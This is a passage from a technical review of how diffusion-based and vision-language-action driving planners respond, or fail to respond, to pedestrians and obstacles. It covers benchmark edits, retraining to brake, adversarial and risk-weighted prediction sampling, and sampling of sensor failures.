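The most direct test so far is *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Limerick and the car-parts maker Valeo. They took 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, and rendered an object into the camera images, exactly on the human driver's path. The object was a pedestrian walking across at 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian standing still, or a stationary car. They placed it at the point the front bumper reached 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. Everything else in the image stayed the same, and a standard object detector found the inserted object in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images.

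The ego vehicle was travelling at between 5 and 40 km/h. A car at speed v needs a deceleration of v / (2τ) to stop just short of an object it would otherwise reach in τ seconds. At 40 km/h, that is 11 metres per second squared for 0.5 seconds, which is more than tyres allow, but only 2.8 for two seconds. The two-second scenes therefore require about as much braking as a firm stop at a traffic light, not an emergency stop. The same is true of the running example, where the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car at 36 km/h, or two seconds away.

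Theodoridis and colleagues tested six models that plan from camera images. Four are vision-language-action models, which are driving models built on a language model that can process images. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are built on a video generator. Five of the six generate trajectories by diffusion or flow matching, while AutoVLA generates its trajectory as a sequence of word-like tokens.

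For each scene, the group used a model to generate one plan from the original image and one from the edited image, then scored both as if the object were there. A plan counted as safe if it caused no at-fault collision and, on the NAVSIM scenes, stayed on the drivable area. The difference between the two safety rates is the gain from having the object in the image. A model that doesn't respond to pedestrians shows no gain, even if it drives slowly. The rules were stricter than NAVSIM's because they counted hitting a pedestrian with the side of the car as the car's fault.

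This table gives the gain for the standing pedestrian, in percentage points, by how far ahead the pedestrian stood. The last column gives the change in the car's average speed at contact, for scenes in which both plans ended in a collision.

| Model | Scenes | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | Change in contact speed at 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | +0.2 | +5.1 | +21.6 | +35.7 | −8.8 km/h |
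| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 0.0 | +0.6 | +8.6 | +15.9 | −5.9 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +3.7 | +11.9 | +17.6 | −4.8 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 0.0 | +3.3 | +9.4 | +12.3 | −2.5 km/h |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 | −0.9 km/h |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 km/h |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.3 km/h |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −1.2 km/h |

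The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 on NVIDIA's scenes with the pedestrian two seconds ahead, where 62 percent of the plans still ended in an at-fault collision. The four models trained on NAVSIM hardly responded to the pedestrian. When a crossing pedestrian was in the image, about a third of AutoVLA's plans differed from the original plan by less than 5 centimetres on average.

Unavoidable collisions do not explain this. The hardest braking could not have prevented a collision in 22 percent of the half-second scenes from NAVSIM and 28 percent of those from NVIDIA, but no such cases occurred at longer distances, and leaving them out changed the gains by at most 0.2 points. Artificial-looking pedestrians do not fully explain it either. In 308 unedited images with a real car standing ahead, the group changed only the speed given to the models, so that the self-driving car seemed to be closing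 in on the other car. With the obstacle 1.5 seconds away, where braking at 3 metres per second squared would have been enough, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM made a safe plan in at most 1 percent of scenes.

Seeing an obstacle can reduce the speed of a collision even when the planner fails to avoid it, and the safety rate doesn't measure this benefit. When Alpamayo 1.5 failed to avoid the standing pedestrian two seconds ahead on NVIDIA's scenes, its average speed at contact was 12.5 km/h with the pedestrian visible and 21.3 km/h without. The car has about a third as much kinetic energy at the lower speed. For the four NAVSIM-trained models, the reduction in contact speed stayed below 2 km/h for every object and distance.

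Each result rests on a single plan per image. The group used the same random seed for the original and the edited image, so that any difference came from the object rather than from random noise. This is a good way to measure a reaction, but it doesn't show what plans the model would have drawn with other noise. A car that ranks 32 samples might still have found a stop among them.

### Thirty-two draws per scene

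Theodoridis and colleagues checked this for one planner, ReCogDrive, because they wanted to teach it to brake with reinforcement learning. This method draws a group of plans for each scene, scores them, and makes those that score above average more likely. If every plan in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that scene, so the researchers needed to know how often a group contained a plan worth reinforcing.

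They made 300 hazard scenes, 100 for each kind of object, with the object 1.5 or 2.0 seconds ahead. For each scene they drew groups of 8, 16 and 32 plans from the version of ReCogDrive trained by imitation alone, and scored the plans with NAVSIM's own score, PDMS. They then counted the scenes that had a "signal" and those that had a "safe signal". A scene had a signal if the plans in the group did not all get the same score. It had a safe signal if at least one plan in the group was safe under the stricter rules and scored above the group's average.

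| Share of scenes with | All objects | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a signal, 8 draws | 12.7% | 29% | 9% | 0% |
| a signal, 16 draws | 19.7% | 43% | 16% | 0% |
| a signal, 32 draws | 26.3% | 53% | 26% | 0% |
| a safe signal, 8 draws | 0.3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| a safe signal, 16 draws | 1.0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| a safe signal, 32 draws | 1.3% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

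With 32 samples per scene, PDMS rewarded at least one sample in 26.3 percent of the 300 scenes, but only 1.3 percent (four scenes) had a rewarded sample that was safe. The gap is large because PDMS often rewarded a plan whose simulated motion missed the pedestrian or only grazed them from the side, even though the planned trajectory ran into them. A planner that ranked its 32 samples by PDMS could have picked one of these unsafe plans.

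The 1.3 percent could miss some scenes with a safe sample. It would not count a scene where all 32 plans were equally good stops, because equal scores give no signal, or one where a safe plan scored below average because other plans got undeserved credit. Both cases are probably uncommon, because the released version of ReCogDrive made a safe plan in fewer than 2 percent of the main test's scenes at these distances. In the column for the stationary car, all 32 plans got the same score in each of the 100 scenes, which very likely means that all 3,200 hit the car.

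If every scene had the same chance per draw, four scenes in 300 would put that chance at about 0.04 percent, and 95 percent coverage would take some 7,000 draws. Four scenes are too few for a precise estimate, and the chance is not the same in every scene. If it were, a signal rate of 12.7 percent at 8 draws would grow to 42 percent at 32, but it grew only to 26 percent. Some scenes produce varied outcomes readily and others hardly ever do, so most extra draws go to scenes where they are least useful.

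ReCogDrive's samples almost never include the emergency stop. The test shows this more directly than a score would, but it covered only one planner, in its imitation-trained version with the sampling settings of its reinforcement-learning stage. A planner with less mode collapse could do better.

### Thirty-two draws and a trained scorer

RAPiD, the faster version of Diffusion Planner, allows a comparison in closed loop. Reddy and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce Diffusion Planner's output in two denoising steps. This network draws 32 trajectories in one batch, and a learned critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. They trained the critic on recorded drives and on Diffusion Planner's simulated drives, which a rule-based scorer had graded for collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress.

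On nuPlan with reactive traffic, RAPiD scored 79.2 with a single sampled trajectory and the same when one of 32 was picked at random. When the critic chose among the 32, the score rose to 82.1, so the extra samples helped only when the critic ranked them. Drawing more than 32 brought no further gain. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the critic is more likely to overrate a bad trajectory when there are more candidates.

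interPlan, a benchmark that adds unusual events to nuPlan scenes, has a separate category for pedestrians stepping out. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a pedestrian crosses in the middle of the road. Diffusion Planner plans a trajectory straight through the pedestrian's position, does not correct it in time, and hits them. RAPiD almost stops, waits until the lane is clear, and drives on.

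The scores for the whole category are much less encouraging. Over ten such scenarios, Diffusion Planner scored 26 out of 100 and RAPiD 27, while IDM, a simple rule that follows the lane and keeps its distance from whatever is ahead, scored 66. RAPiD's 32 candidates and its critic trained on safety scores therefore made almost no difference. Either the candidates seldom included a stop, which is plausible for a network trained to copy Diffusion Planner, or the critic failed to prefer it. Reddy and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 candidates avoided the pedestrian, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

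Since Diffusion Planner receives the positions of other road users as data, poor eyesight cannot explain its collision with the jaywalker.

### From detecting the hazard to braking

Models that work from images show the same gap. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the explanations from the two Alpamayo models with the trajectories that followed. When they inserted a pedestrian into NVIDIA's scenes, the vast majority of explanations switched to slowing or stopping, but most of the trajectories did not slow enough to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Replacing the explanation with an instruction to come to a full stop immediately raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half of the scenes. No instruction changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points.

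Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, examined the internals of Alpamayo 1.5 to find where information about an obstacle is lost. They built pairs of simulated scenes in CARLA that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood 8 to 30 metres ahead, and drew six trajectories for each. Of these trajectories, 58 percent hit the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier, given only the model's internal representation of the images, distinguished the scenes with an obstacle from those without one almost perfectly.

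The plan depended mostly on how fast the car was already going. In 273 recorded scenes, the planned distance had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the car's current speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object ahead. Deleting the car's recent motion from the input shifted the plan along the road about ten times as much as blacking out the cameras. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10 to 99 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Zheng and colleagues left the car's own speed out of Diffusion Planner's inputs to avoid this kind of shortcut, but the jaywalking case suggests that this is not enough.

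An open-loop test might be too harsh here, since a real car replans several times a second and can brake harder as the obstacle gets closer. Cercola and colleagues therefore let the model drive in a simulator built from recorded scenes. When they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead, frontal collisions rose from about one in four drives to about four in five, although stopping would have required braking at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared. In a cleaner version, they made a car from the recording stop at a position it had previously occupied. In the 24 scenes where the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13.

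The network can still produce a stop. Cercola and colleagues kept the weights and starting noise the same but changed the sampling so that each step also pushed the trajectory towards stopping before the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied. The share of trajectories that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and every remaining case was at 8 metres, where a car or truck leaves too little room. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. A real car would have to estimate the obstacle's position. An estimate read from the model's representation worked on new CARLA sites, but the same readout failed in the other simulator.

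Cercola and colleagues argue that choosing among the unmodified samples would not have been enough, because all six trajectories hit the obstacle in 21.5 percent of their recorded scenes. But they also report that only 2.5 percent of trajectories hit it on the recorded scenes with normal input. The two figures cannot describe the same set of plans, so the 21.5 percent is weak evidence. The 13 collisions in 24 drives better support the claim that ordinary sampling falls short.

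### Pedestrians removed from the picture

Removing a real pedestrian from a scene avoids the concern that an added one may look artificial. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, using image-editing software to fill in the background. They compared the plans with and without the pedestrian for six models, including DiffusionDrive, its successor DiffusionDriveV2 and Alpamayo 1.5. Since the car was standing still in most of the recordings, they also gave the models an input speed of 4 or 8 metres per second.

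In 787 combinations of model, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, so a reaction was necessary. A reaction counted as avoidance if the plan moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of distance from the pedestrian. Only 15 of the 787 (1.9 percent) met both criteria. The pedestrian changed the length of the median plan by at most 8 centimetres. Darkening the image to look like night moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did.

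DiffusionDrive's low collision rate is misleading. On scenes from a second dataset, nuScenes, it hit the pedestrian in 7.6 percent of cases at 8 metres per second, against 32 percent for AutoVLA. But when the pedestrian was erased from the image, its plans would still have hit them in 9.2 percent of cases, so seeing the pedestrian made little difference. It seldom reached the pedestrian because it planned only half the distance that the human driver covered. Yang and colleagues warn that further training that lengthens its plans could remove this protection. The plans may be short partly because DiffusionDrive was trained on NAVSIM and nuScenes was unfamiliar. In the few Singapore scenes where its plan did respond, it mostly moved away from the pedestrian, by a median of 2.2 metres.

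*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edited hazards into 3,181 nuScenes images, including pedestrians who suddenly appear, blocked lanes and collapsed road surfaces. All seven planners it tested drove into the hazard area in at least 78 percent of cases. The seven include neither DiffusionDrive nor Alpamayo, which suggests that the weakness is not limited to diffusion planners. The measure is crude for pedestrians because it checks whether the car's planned path ever touches a fixed area on the ground. A plan that waits for the pedestrian to cross and then drives on would also fail.

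All three editing studies are open-loop. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) runs a closed-loop test that adds moving, computer-generated pedestrians to reconstructed scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision-avoidance subscore fell from 99.0 to 86.2, and its route completion fell from 99.0 to 62.8 because a collision ends the drive. Across the seven models tested, the average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, while the subscore for staying on the road barely changed.

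### Teaching a planner to stop

More training of the usual kind can make the reaction weaker. Theodoridis and colleagues tested the versions of ReCogDrive released after each training stage on scenes below 20 km/h with the object two seconds ahead. From the first stage to the last, the NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the gain from seeing a standing pedestrian fell from 5.0 points to 0.6, and for a stationary car it fell from 10.4 to 3.3. The first stage outputs the trajectory differently from the later ones, so not all of the drop comes from the training. But SimWAM showed the same pattern between imitation and reinforcement learning, with no change in how it outputs the trajectory.

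Reinforcement learning on hazard scenes offered little hope, since the samples gave it almost nothing to reinforce. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore wrote the missing plans themselves. They edited objects into 1,957 NAVSIM training scenes and calculated a braking trajectory for each. It follows the path that the human drove, but slows down at a constant rate:

a = min( v₀² / (2 · Δs), 8 ) metres per second squared

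Here v₀ is the initial speed and Δs is the distance to a point one metre before the object. If 8 metres per second squared is not enough to stop in time, the target trajectory still brakes as hard as possible.

A model trained only on these scenes might learn to brake whenever an image looks edited. To prevent this, the group added an equal number of scenes in which the same objects stood or moved beside the path, with the human's original trajectory as the target. Ordinary scenes made up the remaining third of the training data. Starting from the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive, the group adjusted only the part that generates trajectories and left the image and language part unchanged. Training took 276 updates.

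| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from seeing the inserted object | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Change in contact speed when both plans collide | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| Gain from seeing an animal, absent from training | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans for a real stationary car | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Average contact speed with that car | 21.4 km/h | 14.3 km/h |
| NAVSIM score (PDMS) | 86.2 | 86.0 |

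These figures are averages over all four distances, including the half-second scenes where some collisions are unavoidable. The model also improved on animals and on unedited images of real cars, so it is unlikely that it merely learned to recognise pasted objects. Retraining barely worsened driving in the original scenes without an object. The retrained model planned at least 20 percent less distance in only 0.9 percent of these cases, and the small loss in PDMS came mainly from slower progress. In a similar experiment, *OnCue* reports that training another planner, LatentDriver, on demonstrations of avoidance raised its rate of safe responses to hidden objects from 6.5 to 37.8 percent.

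After retraining, each test still drew only one plan per scene, so the gain came from a higher probability p of a stop in a single draw. Raising p increases coverage far more than raising the number of draws, K. If p rises from 0.04 percent to 40 percent, the chance that six draws include a stop rises from 0.2 percent to 95 percent, at least in scenes where the model has learned to stop.

The test is open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the retrained ReCogDrive would brake at the right moment over many planning cycles, or brake unnecessarily during hours of ordinary driving. The pedestrians are computer graphics, and the real scenes contain only stationary cars and use an invented speed. Nearly half of the plans in those scenes still hit the car. The training targets teach only braking, not steering around the pedestrian, so they don't prepare the model for cases where the car is too close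 to stop but the next lane is free.

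## Does it help to sample what other road users might do?

If a planner samples several possible futures for a pedestrian between parked cars, it can check each of its own plans against all of them and reject any that works only if the pedestrian stays put. Hand-written rules can supply the car's plans, including a slower one, while the diffusion model supplies only the pedestrian's possible futures.

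In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, Zhao and Soatto (2025) tested this idea on pedestrians who step into the road. They call their method mixed adversarial diffusion (MAD).

### Normal and adversarial futures

MAD takes its candidate plans from PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner that follows the centre line of a lane. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that makes fifteen plans by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane. PDM-Closed simulates each plan and penalises it for collisions, short times to collision, slow progress, discomfort, speeding and leaving the road.

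The original PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users keep their current velocity, so it predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there.

Zhao and Soatto replace this assumption with samples from MotionDiffuser, the diffusion model of joint movements, which they trained on about 160,000 nuPlan scenes. The trained model predicts normal behaviour and gives too little probability to people running in front of cars, because they seldom do so in the recordings.

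MAD therefore draws a second, adversarial set of predictions while the car is driving. For each candidate plan, it finds the road user whose predicted path comes closest to the plan. Each denoising step then also pushes that path towards the plan by reducing the average distance between them, while the ordinary denoising keeps the predicted movement roughly realistic. If the plan is to drive on quickly, MAD might predict a pedestrian who runs at once. If the plan is slower, it might predict one who sets off later. The method needs no collection of recorded or simulated accidents.

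The score of a plan is its expected cost over a mixture of the two sets:

J(plan) = (1 − w) · average cost over normal predictions + w · average cost over adversarial predictions

Zhao and Soatto set w to 0.8 and use ten predictions per plan, two normal and eight adversarial. The car follows the plan with the lowest J. Evaluating fifteen plans would require 150 predictions per planning cycle, and they don't report a running time.

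### A pedestrian who will probably wait

Suppose a planner assigns keeping speed a penalty of 0 if the pedestrian waits and 1 if they run, and assigns braking a penalty of 0.3 either way, for the lost time and discomfort. If the predicted chance of running is 2 percent, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 0.02, so the planner keeps speed. It would brake only if the chance exceeded 30 percent.

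If the pedestrian runs in all eight adversarial predictions, the cost of keeping speed is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.02 = 0.804, and the planner brakes.

The 80 percent is a weight tuned as a hedge, far above the share of pedestrians at the kerb who would be expected to run out. With these costs, any weight above about 29 percent makes the planner brake. If the 2 percent and the costs were right, the expected cost of braking would be fifteen times that of driving on, so the hedge makes sense only if the 2 percent or the costs are wrong.

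The 2 percent probability is probably too low, because the recordings hardly contain this behaviour. The collision cost of 1 is also far too low, because hitting a pedestrian is much more than three times as bad as braking for no reason. Zhao and Soatto note that their planner's cost function has an upper limit, so it cannot represent how bad a fatal collision is. If a collision had a cost of 100 in the example, keeping speed would have an average cost of 2, and the planner would brake without any adversarial predictions.

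Sampling what other road users might do helps a planner prepare for someone running only if at least one sample includes it. If each sample has a 2 percent chance of including a runner, ten ordinary samples will include none 82 percent of the time.

### Other ways to weigh the predictions

Most cautious planners keep the predictions as they are and change how they combine the costs. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) places the rules for doing this on a scale from risk neutrality, which uses the expected cost, to extreme risk aversion, which uses the worst case. According to the paper, there is arguably no firm theoretical basis for choosing among them. Zhao and Soatto compared MAD with four such rules, each using only normal predictions.

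- Expected cost is the average over all predictions.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst part of the predictions. If the costs of N predictions run from the highest, c₁, to the lowest, and the worst share α contains k = α · N of them, then CVaR = (c₁ + … + cₖ) / k. Zhao and Soatto used the worst half.
- The worst-case cost is the cost under the single worst prediction, c₁.
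- A collision limit rejects every plan that collides in more than a set share of the predictions, and chooses among the rest by expected cost. The two versions in the test had limits of 0 and 10 percent.

With the costs from the example, the choice depends on how many of the ten predictions show the pedestrian running.

| Rule | No runner | One runner | Two runners | Four runners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
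| Expected cost | keep speed | keep speed | keep speed | brake |
| CVaR, worst half | keep speed | keep speed | brake | brake |
| Collision limit 10 percent | keep speed | keep speed | brake | brake |
| Collision limit 0 | keep speed | brake | brake | brake |
| Worst case | keep speed | brake | brake | brake |

A risk measure can only give more weight to futures the model has sampled. If none of them contains a runner, even the worst-case rule keeps the car at the same speed. MAD avoids this problem by forcing dangerous futures into the sample.

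*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) likewise points out that a tail average such as CVaR describes the predicted distribution and does not certify what will happen. On 300 nuPlan drives, Chang and Ahmed compared the predicted clearance of PDM-Closed's chosen plan with its clearance from the other road users' recorded movements. From past errors, they calculated how much to subtract from a predicted clearance so that the actual clearance is at least as large as the result in at least 90 percent of new drives. They had to subtract 1.43 metres when using a single predicted future, but only 0.03 metres when using CVaR over sampled futures.

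Sampling therefore made the predicted clearances much more accurate in ordinary traffic. But the guarantee applies only to new drives that resemble the 300, and it allows one in ten to fall short. It can still hold even if every drive in which a pedestrian steps out falls short, because such drives occur only once in thousands.

### Results with jaywalkers and red-light runners

Zhao and Soatto built three groups of scenarios in the nuPlan simulator because their baselines all scored between 91 and 92 on its standard closed-loop benchmark, too close together to distinguish. In the first group, a pedestrian stands beside the road and then either runs or walks slowly across. The car has to slow down for the runner, but it should speed up slightly to pass the slow walker before they reach its lane. If it slows down instead, the walker enters the lane when the car probably has too little room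 left to stop. The second group adds several cars that drive normally, and in the third a vehicle runs a red light.

The table gives nuPlan closed-loop scores out of 100. The columns for runners and slow walkers come from the first group.

| Planner | Overall | Runner | Slow walker | Pedestrian with other cars | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
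| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| CVaR, worst half | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 86.5 |
| Collision limit 0 | 81.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Collision limit 10 percent | 81.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| MAD | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 85.5 | 87.2 |

MAD has the best overall score, but the worst-case planner scores 91.9 on the runner against MAD's 74.2. On the slow walker, the worst-case planner scores 49.0 and falls behind MAD. The first group weighs the two pedestrians equally, and the worst-case planner would beat MAD there only if runners made up more than about three quarters of the cases. The ranking therefore depends on how common each kind of pedestrian is on real roads, which Zhao and Soatto do not estimate.

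How much caution lowers the score also depends on the details of the scene. On slow walkers, the worst-case planner scored 49.0 without other cars and, judging from the averages, about 84 with them.

Zhao and Soatto also varied the adversarial weight in the first group.

| Adversarial weight w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 62.1 |

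When all predictions were adversarial, the score fell to 62.1, below even the constant-velocity planner's 68.1, so the two normal predictions out of ten matter a great deal. Without them, the planner probably brakes for the slow walker as the worst-case planner does, although the paper does not split this result by type of pedestrian. Setting the strength of the push towards the plan to 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 gave the same score. Zhao and Soatto suggest this may be because the diffusion model keeps the predictions realistic, or because the cost function has an upper limit, so a more extreme prediction does not increase it.

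They describe the improvement over CVaR as an 18.8 percent reduction in the error rate. "Error" here means the points missing from a score of 100, which fell from 16.5 to 13.4. It is not a crash rate, and it doesn't measure injuries, because the nuPlan score doesn't account for how hard an impact was.

The scenarios were also built by hand around the danger that MAD was designed to handle. The paper reports no score for MAD on ordinary driving, where a planner with an 80 percent adversarial weight might brake for many pedestrians who would not have stepped out.

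### How much do the samples matter?

Replacing the constant-velocity assumption with ordinary diffusion predictions produced the largest gain in the table, 13.3 points overall. Adding the adversarial predictions brought another 7.1 points. The constant-velocity assumption is easy to improve on when every pedestrian starts from rest, as in this test, so the first gain may be smaller in other tests.

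Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, tested sampled futures in ordinary traffic. Their diffusion model draws ten joint futures for the surrounding road users, and a numerical optimiser then adjusts the ego vehicle's plan to account for them. At each checked moment, the optimiser penalises the plan according to how far the worst 10 percent of futures fall short of a minimum distance. Meng and colleagues call this conditional value at risk (CVaR), but 10 percent of ten samples is one sample, so the penalty comes from the worst case alone.

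In 100 closed-loop scenes from a Waymo dataset, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements, the planner finished 96 percent without a collision or leaving its route. DIPP, a similar planner that uses one predicted future, finished 67 percent. On scenes from a second dataset, Argoverse 2, the planner finished 92 percent and DIPP finished 93 percent.

The sampled futures explain little of the planner's lead on the Waymo scenes. When Meng and colleagues instead assumed that everyone keeps their speed and rate of turn, the planner finished 91 percent of scenes, five fewer scenes than with sampling, which could be chance. Success fell to 66 percent when they removed the network's first guess at the ego vehicle's plan. The number of sampled futures made no clear difference, with success at 94, 96 and 95 percent for 5, 10 and 20 futures.

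Distelzweig and colleagues tested DTPP, GameFormer and DIPP, three planners that combine prediction and planning, with perfect predictions, meaning the movements that other road users would actually make. The perfect predictions did not make them drive better. In one nuPlan scene with a pedestrian crossing at an intersection, DTPP hit the pedestrian when it had the perfect prediction but avoided them when it used its own inaccurate one.

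They conclude that these planners use predictions badly, and that a good set of plans for the ego vehicle matters more. For example, knowing that a pedestrian will run doesn't help a planner that never proposes a stop. In their view, planners should use predictions mainly to check the proposed plans for collisions. MAD uses predictions this way, so its results don't contradict theirs.

### When caution blocks every path

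An overly cautious planner can judge every way through a crowd unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless movements. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces one cause to the way cautious predictions add up. Each predicted person blocks some space, and together they can block all of it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder cases, such as a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes how enforcing constraints against hostile traffic during training can also make a planner too conservative in normal traffic.

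Better predictions alone may not solve this. Even with perfect knowledge of each person's path, a robot can freeze if its planner doesn't model how people make room for it. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates passive planners, which treat other people's behaviour as a given, from active ones, which model how others respond to the ego vehicle. MAD's adversarial predictions depend on the ego vehicle's plan, but the bias only pushes them towards a collision, so it never produces a pedestrian who steps back on seeing the car.

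A planner can also limit caution by postponing the decision. In the running example, the pedestrian is two seconds ahead of a car at 36 km/h. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it has nearly 1.4 seconds before it must start braking. It can ease off slightly, watch what the pedestrian does, and still stop in time. If the pedestrian is one second ahead, the car has 0.38 seconds, and postponing helps much less.

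*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion planner that first samples short opening segments for all road users, including the ego vehicle, and discards those that fail a safety check. It then samples several continuations of each remaining opening. Because these continuations share the same opening, the car can carry it out before it is clear which future will occur. If every opening fails the check, the planner triggers an emergency stop.

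Zhong and colleagues rate each plan by its average score across the sampled futures, partly to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case planning. This has the same weakness as the expected-cost rule above. If one sampled future in ten contains a runner, the other nine outweigh it, and if none does, the average doesn't reflect that danger at all.

*RiSE-Drive*, by Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), shows the usual trade-off on NAVSIM. It keeps the 64 candidate plans of an existing planner, DrivoR, and replaces only the scorer. For each plan, a network estimates the outcome under four imagined futures and ranks the plan by

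J = mean − 0.5 · (mean − CVaR) − 0.1 · spread

where CVaR is the average of the worst fifth of the estimated outcomes and the spread is their standard deviation across the four futures. The futures are learned codes inside the network and not diffusion samples, but the principle is the same.

The subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5, which removes about half of the shortfall from a perfect score. Progress fell from 89.1 to 88.7, and from 70.0 to 68.7 in a harder version of the benchmark. The gain in safety is worth these small losses, but most of it came from components other than the risk formula, including the imagined futures. When Zhao and colleagues added their components one at a time, the formula came last and raised the collision subscore from 99.3 to 99.5.

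### Sampling sensor errors at an intersection

A car can also collide because it misjudges where another vehicle is. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses diffusion to generate such errors while the car is driving. An earlier sampler for the same simulated intersection, in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), was used only for testing.

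The ego vehicle enters a four-way intersection from the south, and one other vehicle, the intruder, enters from any of the four roads. The ego vehicle's sensor measures the intruder's position and velocity with random errors. Both vehicles follow IDM, the simple car-following rule, and each run lasts 23 steps. The diffusion model learns which sequences of sensor errors lead to a collision from a given starting situation.

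Wang and colleagues first ran about 800 million ordinary simulations over three weeks, which produced 5,020 collisions. They judged the diffusion models against these collisions. A single model for all four intruder directions learned mostly the failures with an intruder from the north, which were by far the most common, so they trained a separate model for each direction.

Each model needs 1,000 denoising steps, and drawing 1,000 samples takes 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore distilled each model by training a second network to reproduce its output in a single step. Part of this training used a third network, which learned to tell the two models' samples apart while the one-step model learned to make its samples indistinguishable from the original's. The one-step model draws 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds.

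The faster one-step model reproduced less of the range of real failures. Wang and colleagues measured this as coverage, on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell from 0.90 to 0.20 for an intruder from the north and from 0.78 to 0.58 for one from the east. Most of the model's sampled error sequences did not cause a collision. The share that did was only 1 to 2 percent when the intruder came from the east, west or north, and 27 percent when it came from the south.

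At each step the planner draws 200 error sequences, simulates the outcome of each, and keeps the 40 in which the vehicles come closest. At the measured rates, only three to five of the 200 would be collisions for three of the four directions, so most of the 40 are near misses. An optimiser then finds the accelerations that maximise the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any of the 40 predicted intruders at any future moment. This is a worst-case rule, but the ego vehicle must also reach its destination by the last step, so it cannot just stand still.

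Near the intersection, the models can no longer generate new samples, so the planner reuses the last batch of predictions, drops those that no longer match the sensor data, and applies the lowest acceleration that IDM would give for any of the rest.

| | Robust planner | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Collisions per 10,000 runs | 0.846 | 2.231 |
| Collisions in total | 11 | 29 |
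| Runs that did not reach the destination in time | 85.6% | 86.7% |

The difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and the planner was no slower than IDM. But the difference is only 18 crashes, and IDM is a weak baseline because it is a rule for following other cars, not for negotiating intersections. About six in seven runs also ended before the ego vehicle reached its destination, so the test may have missed collisions that would have happened later.

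The baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. IDM had about 6 collisions per million runs in the 800 million simulations but 223 per million in the comparison, although Wang and colleagues describe the configuration as the same. They do not explain the gap, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often IDM crashes.

The simulator, HighwayEnv, has simple road geometry, only one intruder, and no pedestrians or camera images. Wang and colleagues did not run the same optimiser on ordinary random sensor errors, so the drop from 29 crashes to 11 may be due more to the optimiser than to the diffusion samples.

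## Can samples be steered or filtered towards safety?

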